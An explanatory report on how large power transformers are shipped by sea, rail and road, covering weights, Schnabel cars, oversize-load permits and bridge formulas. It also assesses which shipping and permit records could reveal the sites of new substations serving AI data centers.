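# Moving large power transformers: heavy-haul transport, oversize-load permits and what they reveal about new substations

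## What is a large power transformer, and why does its transport matter?

A transformer is a machine that raises or lowers the voltage of alternating current. Power plants generate electricity at one voltage, long transmission lines carry it at a much higher one, and customers use it at lower ones, so the grid needs a transformer wherever the voltage changes. Many are small enough to hang on a pole. At the other end of the scale are large power transformers, which are among the heaviest single objects that travel on public roads. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) draws the line at a capacity of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), roughly enough to supply a load of 100 megawatts, and gives weights of about 100 to 400 tons. In 2024 the department gave 150 to 400 tons. (A ton here is the US short ton of 2,000 pounds; a tonne is 1,000 kilograms,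 or about 1.1 tons.)

Large power transformers stand in substations, the fenced yards where transformers and switches connect power lines of different voltages or connect one large customer to the grid. They travel from the factory by ship, barge or special rail car for much of the way, and often by many-axled trailer at the end. The road journey is slow and easy to see, and it needs official permission, so it may reveal the site of a new substation, including one that supplies a large data center for artificial intelligence (AI).

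### Kilovolts and megavolt-amperes

A transformer has two sets of copper coils, called windings, around a core of thin steel sheets. Alternating current in one winding magnetizes the core first one way and then the other, and the changing magnetism produces a voltage in the other winding. The ratio of turns in the two windings sets the ratio of their voltages.

A real machine makes the units easier to follow. Changzhou Sieyuan Toshiba Transformer's *Environmental Product Declaration* (2025), a document in which the Chinese manufacturer lists the makeup and performance of one model, describes a 200 MVA transformer between 230 kilovolts and 138 kilovolts. A kilovolt (kV) is a thousand volts. Voltage is something like the pressure in a water pipe, and current, in amperes, is the flow. Capacity is the product of the two, with an extra factor of √3 because the grid sends power over three wires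 whose currents peak in turn:

capacity = √3 × voltage × current

A transformer that steps 200 MVA down from 230 kV to 138 kV carries 502 amperes on the high-voltage side and 837 amperes on the low-voltage side. Its high-voltage winding has five turns for every three on the low-voltage winding, so it passes on the same power at a lower voltage and a higher current.

Sending that power at 13.8 kV instead of 138 kV would take ten times the current. The heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current, so a wire of the same resistance would lose a hundred times as much power. Bulk power therefore travels at high voltage, and a customer who wants a lot of it has to connect to the high-voltage lines.

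### How a large data center connects

A large AI data center can draw hundreds of megawatts, more than the local lines that serve shops and houses at about 15 to 35 kV can deliver to one site. So the utility or the data center's owner builds a substation next to the site and runs a transmission line into it. Step-down transformers there lower the voltage for the cables that run around the campus, and smaller transformers at the buildings lower it again for the computers.

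Virginia Transformer's *Data Center Expansion* (2025) describes a modest example, a transformer in West Jordan, Utah, that steps power down from 138 kV to 24.9 kV and has a maximum capacity of 63 MVA. Other sites connect at much higher voltages. Evertiq's *Hyosung secures $287 million US orders for UHV transformers* (2026) reports that the South Korean manufacturer Hyosung won $287 million in orders for new AI data centers in the northern and southern United States. Of that, $163 million was for 765 kV transformers, the highest voltage class on the US grid, and $124 million was for 345 kV transformers.

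At 63 MVA, the Utah unit is not a large power transformer by the Department of Energy's definition, but it would be under the one the US International Trade Commission used in a 2011 trade case, which starts at 60 MVA. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, had a third definition for transmission transformers, which required at least 100 MVA and at least 100 kV on the low-voltage side. A data center's transformer usually delivers power at well under 100 kV, so it would fall outside that category whatever its size. Counts of large power transformers therefore depend on the definition used. This report uses the Department of Energy's threshold of 100 MVA.

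### Where the weight comes from

ABB's *Environmental Product Declaration* (2003) lists the materials in a 250 MVA transformer for 400 and 135 kV that weighs 200 tonnes (220 tons) complete. The core contains 67 tonnes of special magnetic steel. Other steel, mostly in the tank and frame, weighs about 46 tonnes, and the copper weighs 24. The 48 tonnes of oil fill the tank, insulate the windings and carry away their heat. Paper, pressboard, porcelain and small items make up the rest.

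Manufacturers ship a large power transformer without its oil. They also remove the radiators, which cool the oil, and the bushings, the tall insulated posts through which the conductors enter the tank. The oil and these parts travel separately, and crews put them back on site.

Draining the oil and removing other parts lightens a transformer less than one might hope. The clearest figures come from a sale listing, TDI Group's *Transformer Electric Arc Furnace EAF Service 90 MVA*, for a used machine that once fed a steel furnace. Complete, it weighs 257,971 pounds. Draining the oil removes 54,944 pounds, and removing other parts takes off fewer than 10,000 more. The listed shipping weight is 193,333 pounds, about three quarters of the full weight, and more than four fifths of that is core and windings.

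Shipping the core and windings in pieces as well would be unattractive, because workers would have to repeat much of the factory assembly in the field. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, workers stack the core, fit the windings around it, and then dry the whole assembly, because moisture weakens the insulation. The tank has to be ready before the drying ends, or the insulation starts to absorb water again. Final assembly needs a clean room, since even a little dust or moisture can spoil the result, and the factory tests the machine only after that. In ABB's example, the core steel and copper alone weigh about 100 tons, so the assembly would be a very heavy load even without its tank.

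Designers therefore balance shipping constraints against material costs and electrical losses, according to the department. One way to make each piece smaller is to use three single-phase transformers, one for each of the grid's three wires, instead of one machine that handles all three. Each piece is then lighter for the same total capacity, but three deliveries are needed.

The table compares the furnace transformer and ABB's model with three others. Changzhou Sieyuan Toshiba Transformer makes two of them, the 200 MVA model above and a much smaller one from the company's *Environmental Product Declaration* (2024). Pennsylvania Transformer Technology (PTT) made the third, which went to a data center, as reported in Transformer Technology's *PTT Delivers Transformer for Texas Data Center Project* (2026).

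| Transformer | Capacity | Voltage | Weight for transport | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid unit | 40 MVA | 115/34.5 kV | 54 tons | Changzhou Sieyuan Toshiba Transformer |
| Furnace unit | 90 MVA | 34.5/0.7 kV | 97 tons | TDI Group |
| Grid unit | 200 MVA | 230/138 kV | 162 tons | Changzhou Sieyuan Toshiba Transformer |
| Data center unit | 225 MVA | 138 kV (high side) | 185 tons | Transformer Technology |
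| Grid unit | 250 MVA | 400/135 kV | 168 tons | ABB |

These weights may not all cover the same parts. The two Sieyuan figures and the ABB figure exclude the oil but include radiators and bushings, so the loads as transported would be a few tons lighter. The Texas figure is the announced weight, and the announced width of 12 feet suggests that the transformer was already stripped for transport.

Weight rises more slowly than capacity. The 200 MVA model has five times the capacity of the 40 MVA one and about three times the weight. A transformer's weight is only a rough guide to its capacity, because voltage, the number of phases and the losses a buyer will accept all change the amount of steel and copper. The 250 MVA unit, for example, is lighter than the 225 MVA one. The Department of Energy's list of typical transformers includes two 300 MVA step-up units, which raise a power plant's voltage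 for the grid. The three-phase one weighs 185 tons and the single-phase one 225 tons.

Much heavier transformers exist. Virginia Transformer built a 345 MVA unit weighing more than 542,000 pounds, or 271 tons, for Nighthawk, a battery storage project in California. Hitachi Energy describes three single-phase step-up transformers of 700 MVA and about 400 tons each. These figures need some caution, because a transformer can weigh less on a trailer than it does fully assembled. The Nighthawk unit's dimensions, 25 feet high and 22 feet wide, suggest that the published weight is for the complete machine. If it loses a quarter of its weight for the journey, as the furnace transformer does, the load is closer to 200 tons. The heaviest machine on the department's list, at 410 tons, measures 56 by 40 feet and is 45 feet tall. That is too large to move by road in one piece, so the top of the 100-to-400-ton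 range probably overstates what a trailer has to carry.

### Why the road leg needs permission

In the US, a truck and its cargo can ordinarily weigh no more than 40 tons combined. A transformer counts as a non-divisible load, meaning cargo that is impractical to take apart for transport, so it is eligible for an oversize or overweight permit from each state it crosses. The heaviest loads, called superloads, need an individual engineering review of the route and its bridges.

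Even the 40 MVA unit in the table weighs over 40 tons without the truck, so an overweight permit is not enough to identify a *large* power transformer.

### Following the transformers

A government office, an independent researcher, or an inspector under some future agreement on AI might want to know where large computing sites are being built. Large data centers need large substations, which need transformers that are very hard to move discreetly. Earlier stages, such as the purchase, are easier to hide. The U.S. Department of Energy reported that most US utilities disclose neither the winning bid for a transformer nor the winning bidder, and the terms of sale normally bind everyone involved to confidentiality. The move might therefore be the first event an outsider has a chance of noticing.

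Might, because a good deal has to go right. Call any record or sighting of a move that someone outside the project could obtain a trace. Three tests apply to a possible trace, and it can pass one and fail the next:

- Does the trace exist?
- Can an outsider get it?
- Does it reveal something not already known?

Whether there is a road journey to record depends heavily on the route. Parkinson (2026) reports in *Huge 195-tonne transformer arrives at big battery site* that a transformer of about 215 tons travelled 1,300 kilometers by road in Australia, which gives a great many people the chance to see it. The Texas data center's transformer travelled about 1,375 miles by rail and only 11 by truck. Those 11 miles were next to the site, so a record of them would be more useful to a monitor than a record of all the rest. But the road leg was short, and a site with its own rail spur might not need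 one.

A state may hold a permit that gives the date, the weight and every turn of the route, and may publish it, release it months later on request, or keep it closed. These differences matter little to a government with the legal power to demand the file, but they determine whether a researcher can use the permits at all.

The test of new information is probably the hardest to pass. A trace is useful only if the monitor can learn something from it earlier or more exactly than from land records, utility filings or satellite images. Transformer Technology's *Prolec Energy Delivers Key Transformer for Evergy's Atlantic Substation in Kansas* (2025) reports that a 400 MVA transformer reached De Soto, Kansas, by rail in February 2025 and went on by 18-axle trailer to a site about three miles south of town. An observer would have been right to conclude that someone was building a big new substation,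 but the customer was Panasonic's electric-vehicle battery factory, a project that was already public and involved no computing.

Many heavy moves do not indicate a new substation. Constellation's *Calvert Cliffs Refueling Outage Delivers Close to 90 Million in Upgrades* (2026) mentions a 151-ton transformer that came from Alabama to a nuclear plant in Maryland. The plant has been running for decades, but from the roadside the move would have looked much like a delivery to a data center. Such cases are probably not rare. In 2014 the Department of Energy put the average age of the country's large power transformers at about 38 to 40 years, with 70 percent at least 25 years old, and old transformers need replacing at their existing sites.

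## How do transformers travel by sea, river and rail, and what records does that leave?

A large power transformer bound for a US substation may come from South Korea by ship and pass through customs, or it may come from a domestic factory, such as one in Alabama, and go straight onto a train. *Transformer manufacturer's growth boosts CSX's role in U.S. energy sector* (Dean, 2026) describes how the railroad CSX carries Hyundai's transformers out of Montgomery, Alabama, over lines with extra height and width clearance. Hyundai is spending $200 million to enlarge its Montgomery plant. *NS sees heavy-duty business opportunities in renewable energy industry, AI data centers* (Progressive Railroading, 2026) reports that another railroad, Norfolk Southern, serves a Hitachi Energy plant in South Boston, Virginia. Hitachi is expanding that plant for $457 million, partly to supply AI data centers.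 A transformer shipped by rail from either plant to a US site leaves no ship or customs record.

### Why the road comes last

Planners keep a transformer on water and rail as long as they can, because both carry weight more easily than a highway does. US interstate highways ordinarily allow 20,000 pounds on a single axle (Albero Rojas, 2026, *A single transformer weighing 250 tons crossed an ocean and a bay*), while a standard freight car can weigh 286,000 pounds on four axles, or 71,500 pounds per axle. At those limits, a 250-ton transformer needs 25 axles on the road and 7 on the rails, before adding the weight of the trailer or rail car. The road axles also have to be spread over a greater length, because a bridge must hold up everything on its span at once. A barge avoids these limits because the water supports the whole load.

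Long hauls by road are possible but need extensive preparation. Reilly's *Giant Steam Generators to be Moved from Maryland to TMI* describes the plans for taking two 510-ton steam generators from Maryland to the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, through the whole length of Lancaster County. Officials had to arrange temporary bypasses around bridges, move or remove overhead wires, trees and traffic signals, and close roads to all other traffic. A transformer half as heavy would need the same kinds of work, though less of it, and every extra mile of road would add to it.

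### From ship to trailer

Each change of vehicle is a delicate operation. HLI Rail & Rigging's *Transformer from port of entry to foundation* (2017) describes a simple example from New Jersey. A heavy-lift ship brought three transformers to the Port of Newark, where a floating crane able to lift 1,000 tons moved them from the hold onto rail. HLI's crew made brackets to hold them down. After the fastenings passed inspection, a train took the transformers to Ridgefield, where the crew lifted them onto a road trailer. The planners chose rail for most of the route even though Ridgefield is only about a dozen miles from the port.

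A reporter for Truckinginfo, a trade publication, followed a much longer journey to Ohio. Hyundai had built five transformers in South Korea for a new substation north of Columbus. The heaviest weighed 525,800 pounds, or 263 tons. It crossed the Pacific, passed through the Panama Canal, and went up the Mississippi and Ohio rivers to a port. There it moved to a 12-axle rail car, and a special train took it to a siding inside an existing substation at Lewis Center. It traveled the last 17 miles by road.

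At the siding, the crew used a method called jack-and-slide, which needs no crane and so reduces the risk of dropping the load:

1. Jacks lift the body of the rail car to take the weight off its springs. Otherwise the car would rise as the load left it and could upset the transformer.
2. More jacks lift the transformer itself, and the crew lays a pair of steel rails under it. The rails run level from the rail car to the trailer, with steel pedestals supporting them.
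3. Hydraulic rams push the transformer along the rails on Teflon-faced shoes, a couple of feet at a time. The crew sprays the rails with WD-40 to make them more slippery. When the rams reach full stretch, workers reset them in notches farther along and push again.

The crew slid the transformer across on a Friday and drove it away on the Sunday, so it stayed in one small area for at least two days, whereas a moving train passes an observer in a minute or two. This makes a transfer point a good place to look for a transformer, although the reporter needed an invitation to get through the utility's gate at this one.

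Transformers occasionally travel by air instead of by sea. Breakbulk News reports that Hitachi Energy sent transformers of more than 80 tonnes (88 tons) each by road from its factory in Łódź, Poland, to Warsaw, and then to Chicago on an Antonov An-124, one of the world's largest cargo aircraft. The buyer's schedule left too little time for sea transport. The An-124 can lift about 150 tonnes at most, so many large power transformers are too heavy to fly.

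### Flat cars and Schnabel cars

Many transformers travel on heavy flat cars. The deck usually dips between the two sets of wheels so that a tall load sits low enough to pass under bridges. The car in Ohio weighed 291,000 pounds empty. With the transformer aboard, it weighed about 817,000 pounds, or 68,000 pounds on each of its 12 axles. A fully loaded standard freight car puts slightly more weight on each of its four axles.

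A Schnabel car consists of two halves, each with a long arm (*Schnabel* is German for "beak"). It has no deck, so the load hangs between the arms and forms the middle of the car. Workers pin the arms to the base of the load, and the upper parts of the arms press against it near the top. The load's weight pulls on the lower connections and squeezes the upper ones, which keeps the assembly stiff. All the pushing and pulling of the train also passes through the load, so a transformer's tank has to be strong enough to serve as part of a rail car. If a load isn't strong enough, crews put a bridge between the two halves and fasten the load to that (Scott, 2023, *What is a Schnabel car?*).

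A Schnabel car has more height for cargo because it needs no deck, and its arms can also move the load. HLI Rail & Rigging's *The Schnabel Railcars* describes a 20-axle car that entered service in 2018. It carries up to 514 tons between its arms, or 448 tons on a deck that fits between them. Its hydraulics can raise or lower the load by 24 inches to clear a platform or an overhead beam, and shift it sideways by up to 14 inches.

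The sideways shift is for curves. A car turns on pivots near its ends, and on a curve the part between the pivots cuts across the inside. The distance by which the middle swings inward is roughly

swing = (distance between pivots)² ÷ (8 × radius of the curve)

If the pivots are 100 feet apart, the middle of the load swings inward by 37 inches on a curve with a 410-foot radius, which is tight for a railroad. That is enough to hit a signal or a wall that an ordinary car would miss. HLI's car has a mechanism that makes it behave as though its pivots were 20 feet closer together, which would reduce the swing to 23 inches. Shifting the load outward could offset up to 14 of those inches.

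Few such cars exist. The best current count is in the Association of American Railroads' *Recommended Operating Practices for "Schnabel" and Other Special Cars* (2012), circular OT-2-C, revised in August 2026. It lists 36 cars that need special handling, of which eight are coded as Schnabel cars and 28 are flat cars with lowered decks. Five of the Schnabel cars have 20 axles, two have 22, and one, owned by Kasgro Rail Lines, has 36. The Kasgro car can weigh 2,574,000 pounds loaded, or nearly 1,300 tons, but even then each axle carries 71,500 pounds, the same as on a standard freight car. An older report, *Hulking transformers prove a challenge for vulnerable grid* (Sobczak and Behr, 2015), gave an estimate of about 30 Schnabel cars in North America. That is close to the circular's total of 36, so it may include heavy flat cars.

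A monitor might be able to follow all eight Schnabel cars, but someone who watched only those would probably miss most large power transformers, including most of those for data centers. Every car on the association's list has at least 16 axles, and the Ohio transformer needed only 12, even though at 263 tons it was far heavier than the 185-ton transformer that went to the Texas data center.

### Which lines can take the load

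A railroad has to check that a load will fit before agreeing to carry it. Norfolk Southern maps the route with lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and compares the shipment's dimensions with the resulting digital profile of the line, Progressive Railroading reports. If a bridge is too low or the line too narrow, the shipment takes a longer route. Dispatchers also have to keep a wide load from striking trains on the next track. When Norfolk Southern carried wind turbine parts 2,000 miles from Colorado to North Carolina in 2024, state crews had to temporarily remove highway signs where the track ran down the median of a road.

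CSX has a "clearance bureau" for the same purpose, which also checks curves and slopes for anything that could damage the equipment. All this takes time. Sobczak and Behr describe how the Iowa utility MidAmerican Energy replaced a 225-ton transformer as fast as it could, to practice for an emergency. It took 45 days instead of the usual three months or so. So the railroad, the utility and the contractors usually know where a transformer is going weeks before it moves.

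Circular OT-2-C recommends how to handle the train. Railroads must get advance authority from the clearance officers of every line on the route. The first railroad also notifies the others and tells them the value of the car and its cargo. In general, a loaded car on the list travels in a special train of no more than 10 cars, as close behind the locomotive as the track and bridges allow, with an operating officer in attendance. The usual speed limit is 25 miles per hour, but many of the 16-axle flat cars have individual permission to go at 45.

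The 36-axle Schnabel car has stricter rules of its own:

- It travels only in special trains, whether loaded or empty.
- Its top speed is 15 miles per hour loaded and 25 empty.
- People trained to operate its systems ride with it throughout.
- Before authorizing a move, the railroad surveys the track, the clearances and the car's operating needs along the route.

At 15 miles per hour, a 500-mile journey takes more than 33 hours, plus stops. Few freight trains are as conspicuous, but such trains are very rare, and an ordinary transformer on a 12-axle flat car draws less attention.

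Trains carrying transformers are becoming more common. Norfolk Southern told Progressive Railroading in January 2026 that its transformer shipments had risen by about 30 percent in a year. The railroad attributes part of the growth to AI data centers, along with solar and wind farms and the replacement of old grid equipment. An increase in sightings would therefore not mean a matching increase in data centers.

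### From South Korea to Three Mile Island

A delivery in August 2026 shows how the legs of a transformer's journey fit together, and how one weak bridge can determine where it comes off the train. The transformer was going to the Crane Clean Energy Center in Pennsylvania, formerly Unit 1 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Unit 2 partly melted down in 1979, but Unit 1 ran until 2019, and its owner, Constellation, plans to restart it. Microsoft has agreed to buy power from the plant for 20 years to help supply its data centers (Combs, *Microsoft-backed Three Mile Island reboot meets data centre backlash*). The new step-up transformer will raise the generator's output from 23 kV to 230 kV. It serves an existing power plant, and its only connection to AI is Microsoft's contract to buy the power.

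Constellation had been open about the purchase. *Constellation orders transformer to revive Three Mile Island nuclear plant* (Ellichipuram, 2024) reported the order in October 2024, 22 months before the delivery.

Albero Rojas, who draws on state news coverage, gives the fullest account of the journey. A ship carried the transformer from South Korea to Baltimore, a barge took it to Newark, and a train took it to Middletown, Pennsylvania, a few miles north of the plant. A heavy hauler carried it the rest of the way at about 5 miles per hour and arrived shortly after 11 a.m. on August 17.

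He does not say which Newark. The one in New Jersey is much more likely, because it has a seaport with rail connections, where HLI unloaded its three transformers in 2017. Newark, Delaware, is inland. If he meant New Jersey, the route seems odd, because Baltimore is about 60 miles from the plant in a straight line and Newark is about 140. Rail clearance might explain the detour, but that is a guess. The choice may also have depended on which port had the right crane or rail car available.

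The end of the route is easier to explain because *Nuclear Power Plant Infrastructure Evaluations for Removal of Used Nuclear Fuel* (Maheras, Juckett and colleagues, 2026) examined how the federal government might one day remove spent fuel from the plant. The site is on an island in a stretch of the Susquehanna River that ships and barges cannot navigate. Norfolk Southern's line runs along the shore, and a spur of about three quarters of a mile connects it to the island. The spur crosses a 1960s bridge currently rated for only 40 tons, and anything heavier needs an engineering evaluation first.

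Between 1986 and 1990, when the bridge had a higher limit of 50,000 pounds per axle, 22 trains carried debris from the damaged reactor core across it in rail cars that put 38,750 pounds on each axle. A 250-ton transformer on a car like the one in Ohio would put about 66,000 pounds on each axle, which exceeds even the old limit.

Heavy equipment had left the island by a similar route before. *TMI Unit 2*, a set of talking points from the local watchdog group Three Mile Island Alert, describes a plan to truck a 170-ton generator rotor from the plant to a rail siding about two miles north, near Royalton, which is next to Middletown. The precedent would be useful to a monitor because there are few places where a crew can bring a rail car, a heavy trailer and a 250-ton load together, so planners have good reason to reuse them.

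The company dismantling Unit 2 plans to strengthen the bridge and bring the rails up to a modern heavy-freight standard so that it can remove waste. Constellation ordered three transformers, two to share the electrical load and one as a spare. If the bridge work finishes in time, a transformer delivered later might travel all the way by rail, without using public roads.

The published weights for the August delivery disagree. Albero Rojas gives 250 tons, or 500,000 pounds, while Combs gives 262 tonnes, which would be 289 tons. The two figures may cover different parts, since a transformer weighs more with its fittings and oil. Or the 262 may have been in short tons originally, and an editor changed only the spelling. In that case the gap is just 12 tons, which rounding could explain. Neither report settles the question, so the safest estimate is between 250 and 290 tons.

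### Who can see the records

The journey to Crane would have left records at every stage, but those most accessible to the public come from the sea leg, which is farthest from the site. Railroads track their cars to within a few miles but share the locations only with their customers. The table compares the main sources and gives typical delays, which can vary.

| Record | Who can see it | Delay | Location |
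|---|---|---|---|
| Ship-tracking signals | Anyone | Minutes | Position of the ship, to within tens of meters |
| Import manifest | Anyone who pays for the data | Days to weeks | Port of unloading |
| Rail waybill sample, public version | Anyone | One to two years | A region of many counties, or nothing |
| Rail waybill sample, full version | Government agencies and approved users | About a year or more | Rail station |
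| Car-location data | Railroads, car owners and the parties to the shipment | Minutes to hours | Trackside reader or rail yard |
| Enthusiasts' sightings | Anyone who finds them | Minutes to months | Exact, where the photographer gives the place |

**Ship-tracking signals.** International rules require large seagoing ships to broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio every few seconds while under way. Receivers on shore and on satellites pick up the signals, and several websites map the ships' positions almost immediately. US rules extend the requirement to most commercial tugs, so an outsider can often follow a barge by tracking its tug. Federal agencies publish an archive of signals from US waters, which lets researchers trace a voyage months or years later.

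The signals do not identify the cargo. For the Crane delivery, they would have shown a ship from South Korea at a berth in Baltimore and, some time later, a tug on its way to Newark, but nothing linking the two vessels to each other or to a transformer. Ship tracking is therefore useful mainly to someone who already has a ship's name.

**Import manifests.** US law makes part of each arriving ship's cargo list public: the importer or consignee (the party receiving the goods), the foreign shipper, the general nature of the cargo, its gross weight, the ship, and the ports of loading and unloading. Commercial data firms buy these records from US Customs and Border Protection and sell searchable versions.

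An importer can ask the agency to withhold its name and address, and those of its supplier. The request lasts two years and can be renewed. It does not cover the description, weight or port, so a transformer's arrival is harder to hide than its buyer. Very few single objects weigh more than 200 tons, which makes weight a good search term, though a manifest may give one combined weight for the transformer, its radiators and other parts.

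Import manifests are least useful for finding the site, because the importer's address may be that of a head office or a freight agent, and the port can be far away. In the Crane case the manifest would have ended at Baltimore. The barge trip from there to Newark was between two US ports and needed no import manifest, so a researcher who searched the railroads out of Baltimore would have been looking in the wrong place. Transformers that arrive by air are even harder to find, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2020 that the disclosure law covers ships' manifests but not aircraft manifests.

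A waybill lists a rail shipment's origin, destination, contents and weight. The Surface Transportation Board, the federal agency that regulates the railroads' business practices, collects a sample of waybills every year. Since 2021 the sample has included about one in five waybills for small shipments, so a single transformer has about a 20 percent chance of appearing. If three transformers for one site travel on separate waybills, the chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

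The public version of the sample would rarely help even then. It replaces each station with one of about 170 regions, which average some 18 counties, and leaves the region blank if too few stations in it handle that type of freight. Large transformers are unusual freight, so blanks are likely. The file also comes out only once a year, after a long delay. A move in August 2026 might not appear until late 2027 or 2028, when the transformer would probably already be in service. Federal agencies and states can apply to use the full version, which names the stations. It could help them check old cases, but it comes out too late to give warning of new ones.

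**Car-location data.** The railroads' own data has neither problem. Nearly every freight car in North America carries radio tags that trackside readers log as it passes. Railinc, a subsidiary of the Association of American Railroads, distributes the reports to the railroads, the car's owner and the companies involved in the shipment. Manufacturers also often attach a recorder to the transformer to detect jolts that could damage the windings, and many of these log position too.

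Outsiders have no right to any of this, or to the clearance requests and advance notices that the railroads exchange. Those requests and notices may be the most valuable records of the rail leg, since they state the transformer's dimensions, weight and destination before it moves. The railroads are private companies, and freedom-of-information laws do not cover their files. A government with the power to demand the files could follow all 36 cars on the association's list almost in real time and, with some more work, the 12-axle flat cars too.

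**Sightings by rail enthusiasts.** Without that power, a researcher has to rely on people who happen to be near the track. Many enthusiasts photograph unusual trains and post the pictures online, sometimes within minutes. If the number painted on a special car is legible, the researcher can look up how much the car could have been carrying. The association's circular lists each special car by number, with its owner, length, axle count and maximum loaded weight.

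Coverage depends on luck, though, and an unusual rail car may be carrying something other than a transformer. Scott photographed a Schnabel car in Centralia, Washington, in early 2023, when it stood beside a public road for several days while crews prepared it. His article appeared in July. The cargo was part of a generator going from a power plant in Centralia to another near Houston.

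## Why does the road leg need special permission, and how is it granted?

A large power transformer and its trailer can together weigh more than ten times as much as an ordinary loaded truck, and the main danger is to bridges. To get a permit, the carrier (the company moving the load) has to tell the state what it is moving and where the journey starts and ends, so the permit application may be the most informative record of the move.

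### How bridges limit weight

A load strains a bridge span most when its weight is concentrated near the middle, so extra axles help the bridge only if they spread the weight over a greater length. Suppose a 200,000-pound trailer crosses a 60-foot span. If all its axles fit within 20 feet, the span carries the full 200,000 pounds. Doubling the number of axles within the same 20 feet halves the load on each one, which reduces pavement wear, but the span still carries the full weight. If the axles are spaced evenly over 180 feet, the span carries only about a third of the weight at any time.

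The effect is large even for ordinary trucks. The Clermont County Engineer's *Federal Bridge Formula* finds that a short truck causes 53 percent more stress on a short span than an eighteen-wheeler of the same weight. The gap narrows as spans get longer, but more than half of the country's bridges have spans under 60 feet.

Federal limits therefore depend on length as well as weight. Besides the 80,000-pound limit on the whole truck and the 20,000-pound limit on a single axle, the Federal Highway Administration's *Bridge Formula Weights* (2019) gives a limit of 34,000 pounds for a tandem, a pair of axles between 40 and 96 inches apart. In 1975 Congress added a formula that caps the weight on every group of two or more consecutive axles:

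W = 500 × [L × N ÷ (N − 1) + 12 × N + 36]

W is the maximum weight of the group in pounds, to the nearest 500. L is the distance in feet from the group's first axle to its last, and N is the number of axles. For a five-axle truck with 51 feet between its first and last axles, the formula gives 500 × (63.75 + 60 + 36), or 79,875 pounds, which rounds to 80,000.

That truck can still break the rule. In the agency's example, the last four axles carry 68,000 pounds over 35 feet, where the formula allows only 65,500. The owner can remove some cargo or move the axles apart. One more foot is enough, because an exception lets two tandems carry 34,000 pounds each once they span 36 feet.

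### A 460,000-pound transformer in Washington State

In September 2018 the Oregon company Omega Morgan moved a transformer for the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Pacific Northwest's transmission grid. The transformer had come by ship from South Korea to Longview, Washington, and then by rail to a siding at Sundale, near the Columbia River. Omega Morgan hauled it the last 47 miles to the Rock Creek substation over two nights. The Chronicle, a Washington newspaper, reported that the transformer weighed 460,000 pounds and the equipment that moved it weighed 484,800, for a total of 944,800 pounds.

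Comparing this with the formula requires care because published descriptions of the trailer differ. The Chronicle and Heavy Duty Trucking's *Gigantic Load Takes Three Kenworth Trucks to Haul* (2018) describe a 360-foot trailer with 48 axles. Omega Morgan's *Heavy Transformer Transportation Near Portland, Oregon* describes a 144-foot support on two 72-foot trailers, with 48 axles in total. The 360 feet may include the trucks.

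The 48 axles more likely stood side by side in pairs than in single file, with 12 pairs under each 72-foot trailer at intervals of about six feet. The trailer's 18-foot width would fit that arrangement, whereas 24 axles in single file would be about three feet apart, with hardly any room for the tires. The formula deals with how weight is spread along the road, so a side-by-side pair counts once, and N is probably 24, excluding the trucks' own axles.

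With N = 24 and the longest possible L, 360 feet, the formula gives a limit of about 350,000 pounds. The transformer alone weighed 110,000 pounds more. Counting all 48 axles separately would raise the limit to only 490,000 pounds, about half the weight of the convoy. The 484,800 pounds of equipment may or may not include the trucks and the concrete blocks they carried for traction, but the load is far over the limit either way.

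A longer trailer would not have solved the problem. At six-foot intervals, each extra pair of axles adds about 9,000 pounds to the formula's allowance, so a vehicle weighing 944,800 pounds would need 103 pairs and be 612 feet long. The extra trailer length would also push the weight above 944,800 pounds. This calculation is only a comparison, since the federal formula applies to interstates and the convoy used State Route 14, U.S. Highway 97 and smaller roads.

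### Checking the actual bridges

The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) lets states issue permits for non-divisible loads without regard to the axle limits, the gross limit or the formula. Engineers then use the details of each bridge and the trailer to calculate how the two will behave together, whereas the formula has to work for almost any truck on almost any interstate bridge. The engineers move the trailer's axle loads across a model of each span, find the position that strains it most, and compare the result with what the bridge can carry in its present condition.

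In Texas this kind of check starts at 254,300 pounds, according to *Superheavy Loads*, part of the state transportation department's bridge manual. That is the weight of a hypothetical truck with 14,300 pounds on the steering axle and 60,000 on each of four groups of three axles. For lighter overweight trucks, engineers have to assume that a legal-weight truck might be alongside on the same bridge. A heavier load may have to straddle several lanes, which spreads its weight across more of the structure and keeps other trucks from driving beside it, so engineers can usually assume that it is alone.

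The state may need to analyze only some of the bridges on a long route. If an inspector has rated a bridge's deck, beams or supports at 4 or below (poor condition or worse), the reviewers also read the written inspection record. A bridge with a posted weight limit normally rules out an overweight permit, though TxDOT's *Oversize Permits* mentions a special permit when there is no other route.

### Trailers, push trucks and temporary bridges

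A platform trailer has a flat deck over many lines of wheels. Hydraulic cylinders spread the load evenly across the wheels on uneven ground, and the wheels steer along the whole length of the trailer. A dual-lane trailer has axles side by side and takes up roughly two lanes, so more of the beams under a bridge support it. Omega Morgan's *Moving a 315,500-Pound Transformer* describes how the company used one rated at 160 tons to take the transformer, which weighed about 158 tons, from Tacoma to Portland.

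For the heaviest loads, carriers often support the transformer between two groups of axles, much as a Schnabel car does on rail. The gap in the middle can keep both groups from standing on the same short bridge span. Omega Morgan's *We've Got The Power* mentions a 500-ton suspension trailer, used with platform trailers to move seven 335-ton transformers from Laramie to Medicine Bow, Wyoming. So transformers near the top of the 100-to-400-ton range travel by road at least occasionally.

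All this equipment makes the gross weight on a permit a poor guide to the weight of the cargo. In the Washington move, the gross weight was slightly more than twice the cargo's weight. WHIO, an Ohio broadcaster, reported on a 369,000-pound transformer that weighed 595,000 pounds with its truck and trailer, or 1.6 times as much. For two pieces of equipment that went to Purcellville, Virginia, in 2010, the ratios were 2.2 and 2.0, based on figures in Shiffler's *Double duty for Miller Transfer* (2010). If those cases are typical, a permit for 500,000 pounds could mean a cargo of about 115 to 155 tons.

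One truck often cannot move such a load uphill. On a move in Washington, one truck pulled and two pushed, and on the steepest grades a fourth, weighed down with concrete, helped pull. The drivers coordinated their throttles by radio. On sharp turns the convoy slowed to walking pace while two people steered the trailers to match the trucks, according to Construction Equipment Guide. Crews had already widened a gravel road from 16 feet to 20 and reduced the slope near the rail siding from 16 percent to 15. The trailer was 18 feet wide and traveled 14 miles on a 20-foot-wide road.

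When a bridge is too weak and there is no suitable detour, a carrier can lay a temporary bridge over it so that the old one doesn't bear the load. Omega Morgan calls this a "bridge jump" and used one for a 179,000-pound transformer. That is less than 90 tons, so even a transformer below the usual weight range can be too heavy for a bridge on a small road. Temporary bridges take time to build and remove, so observers can watch for them too.

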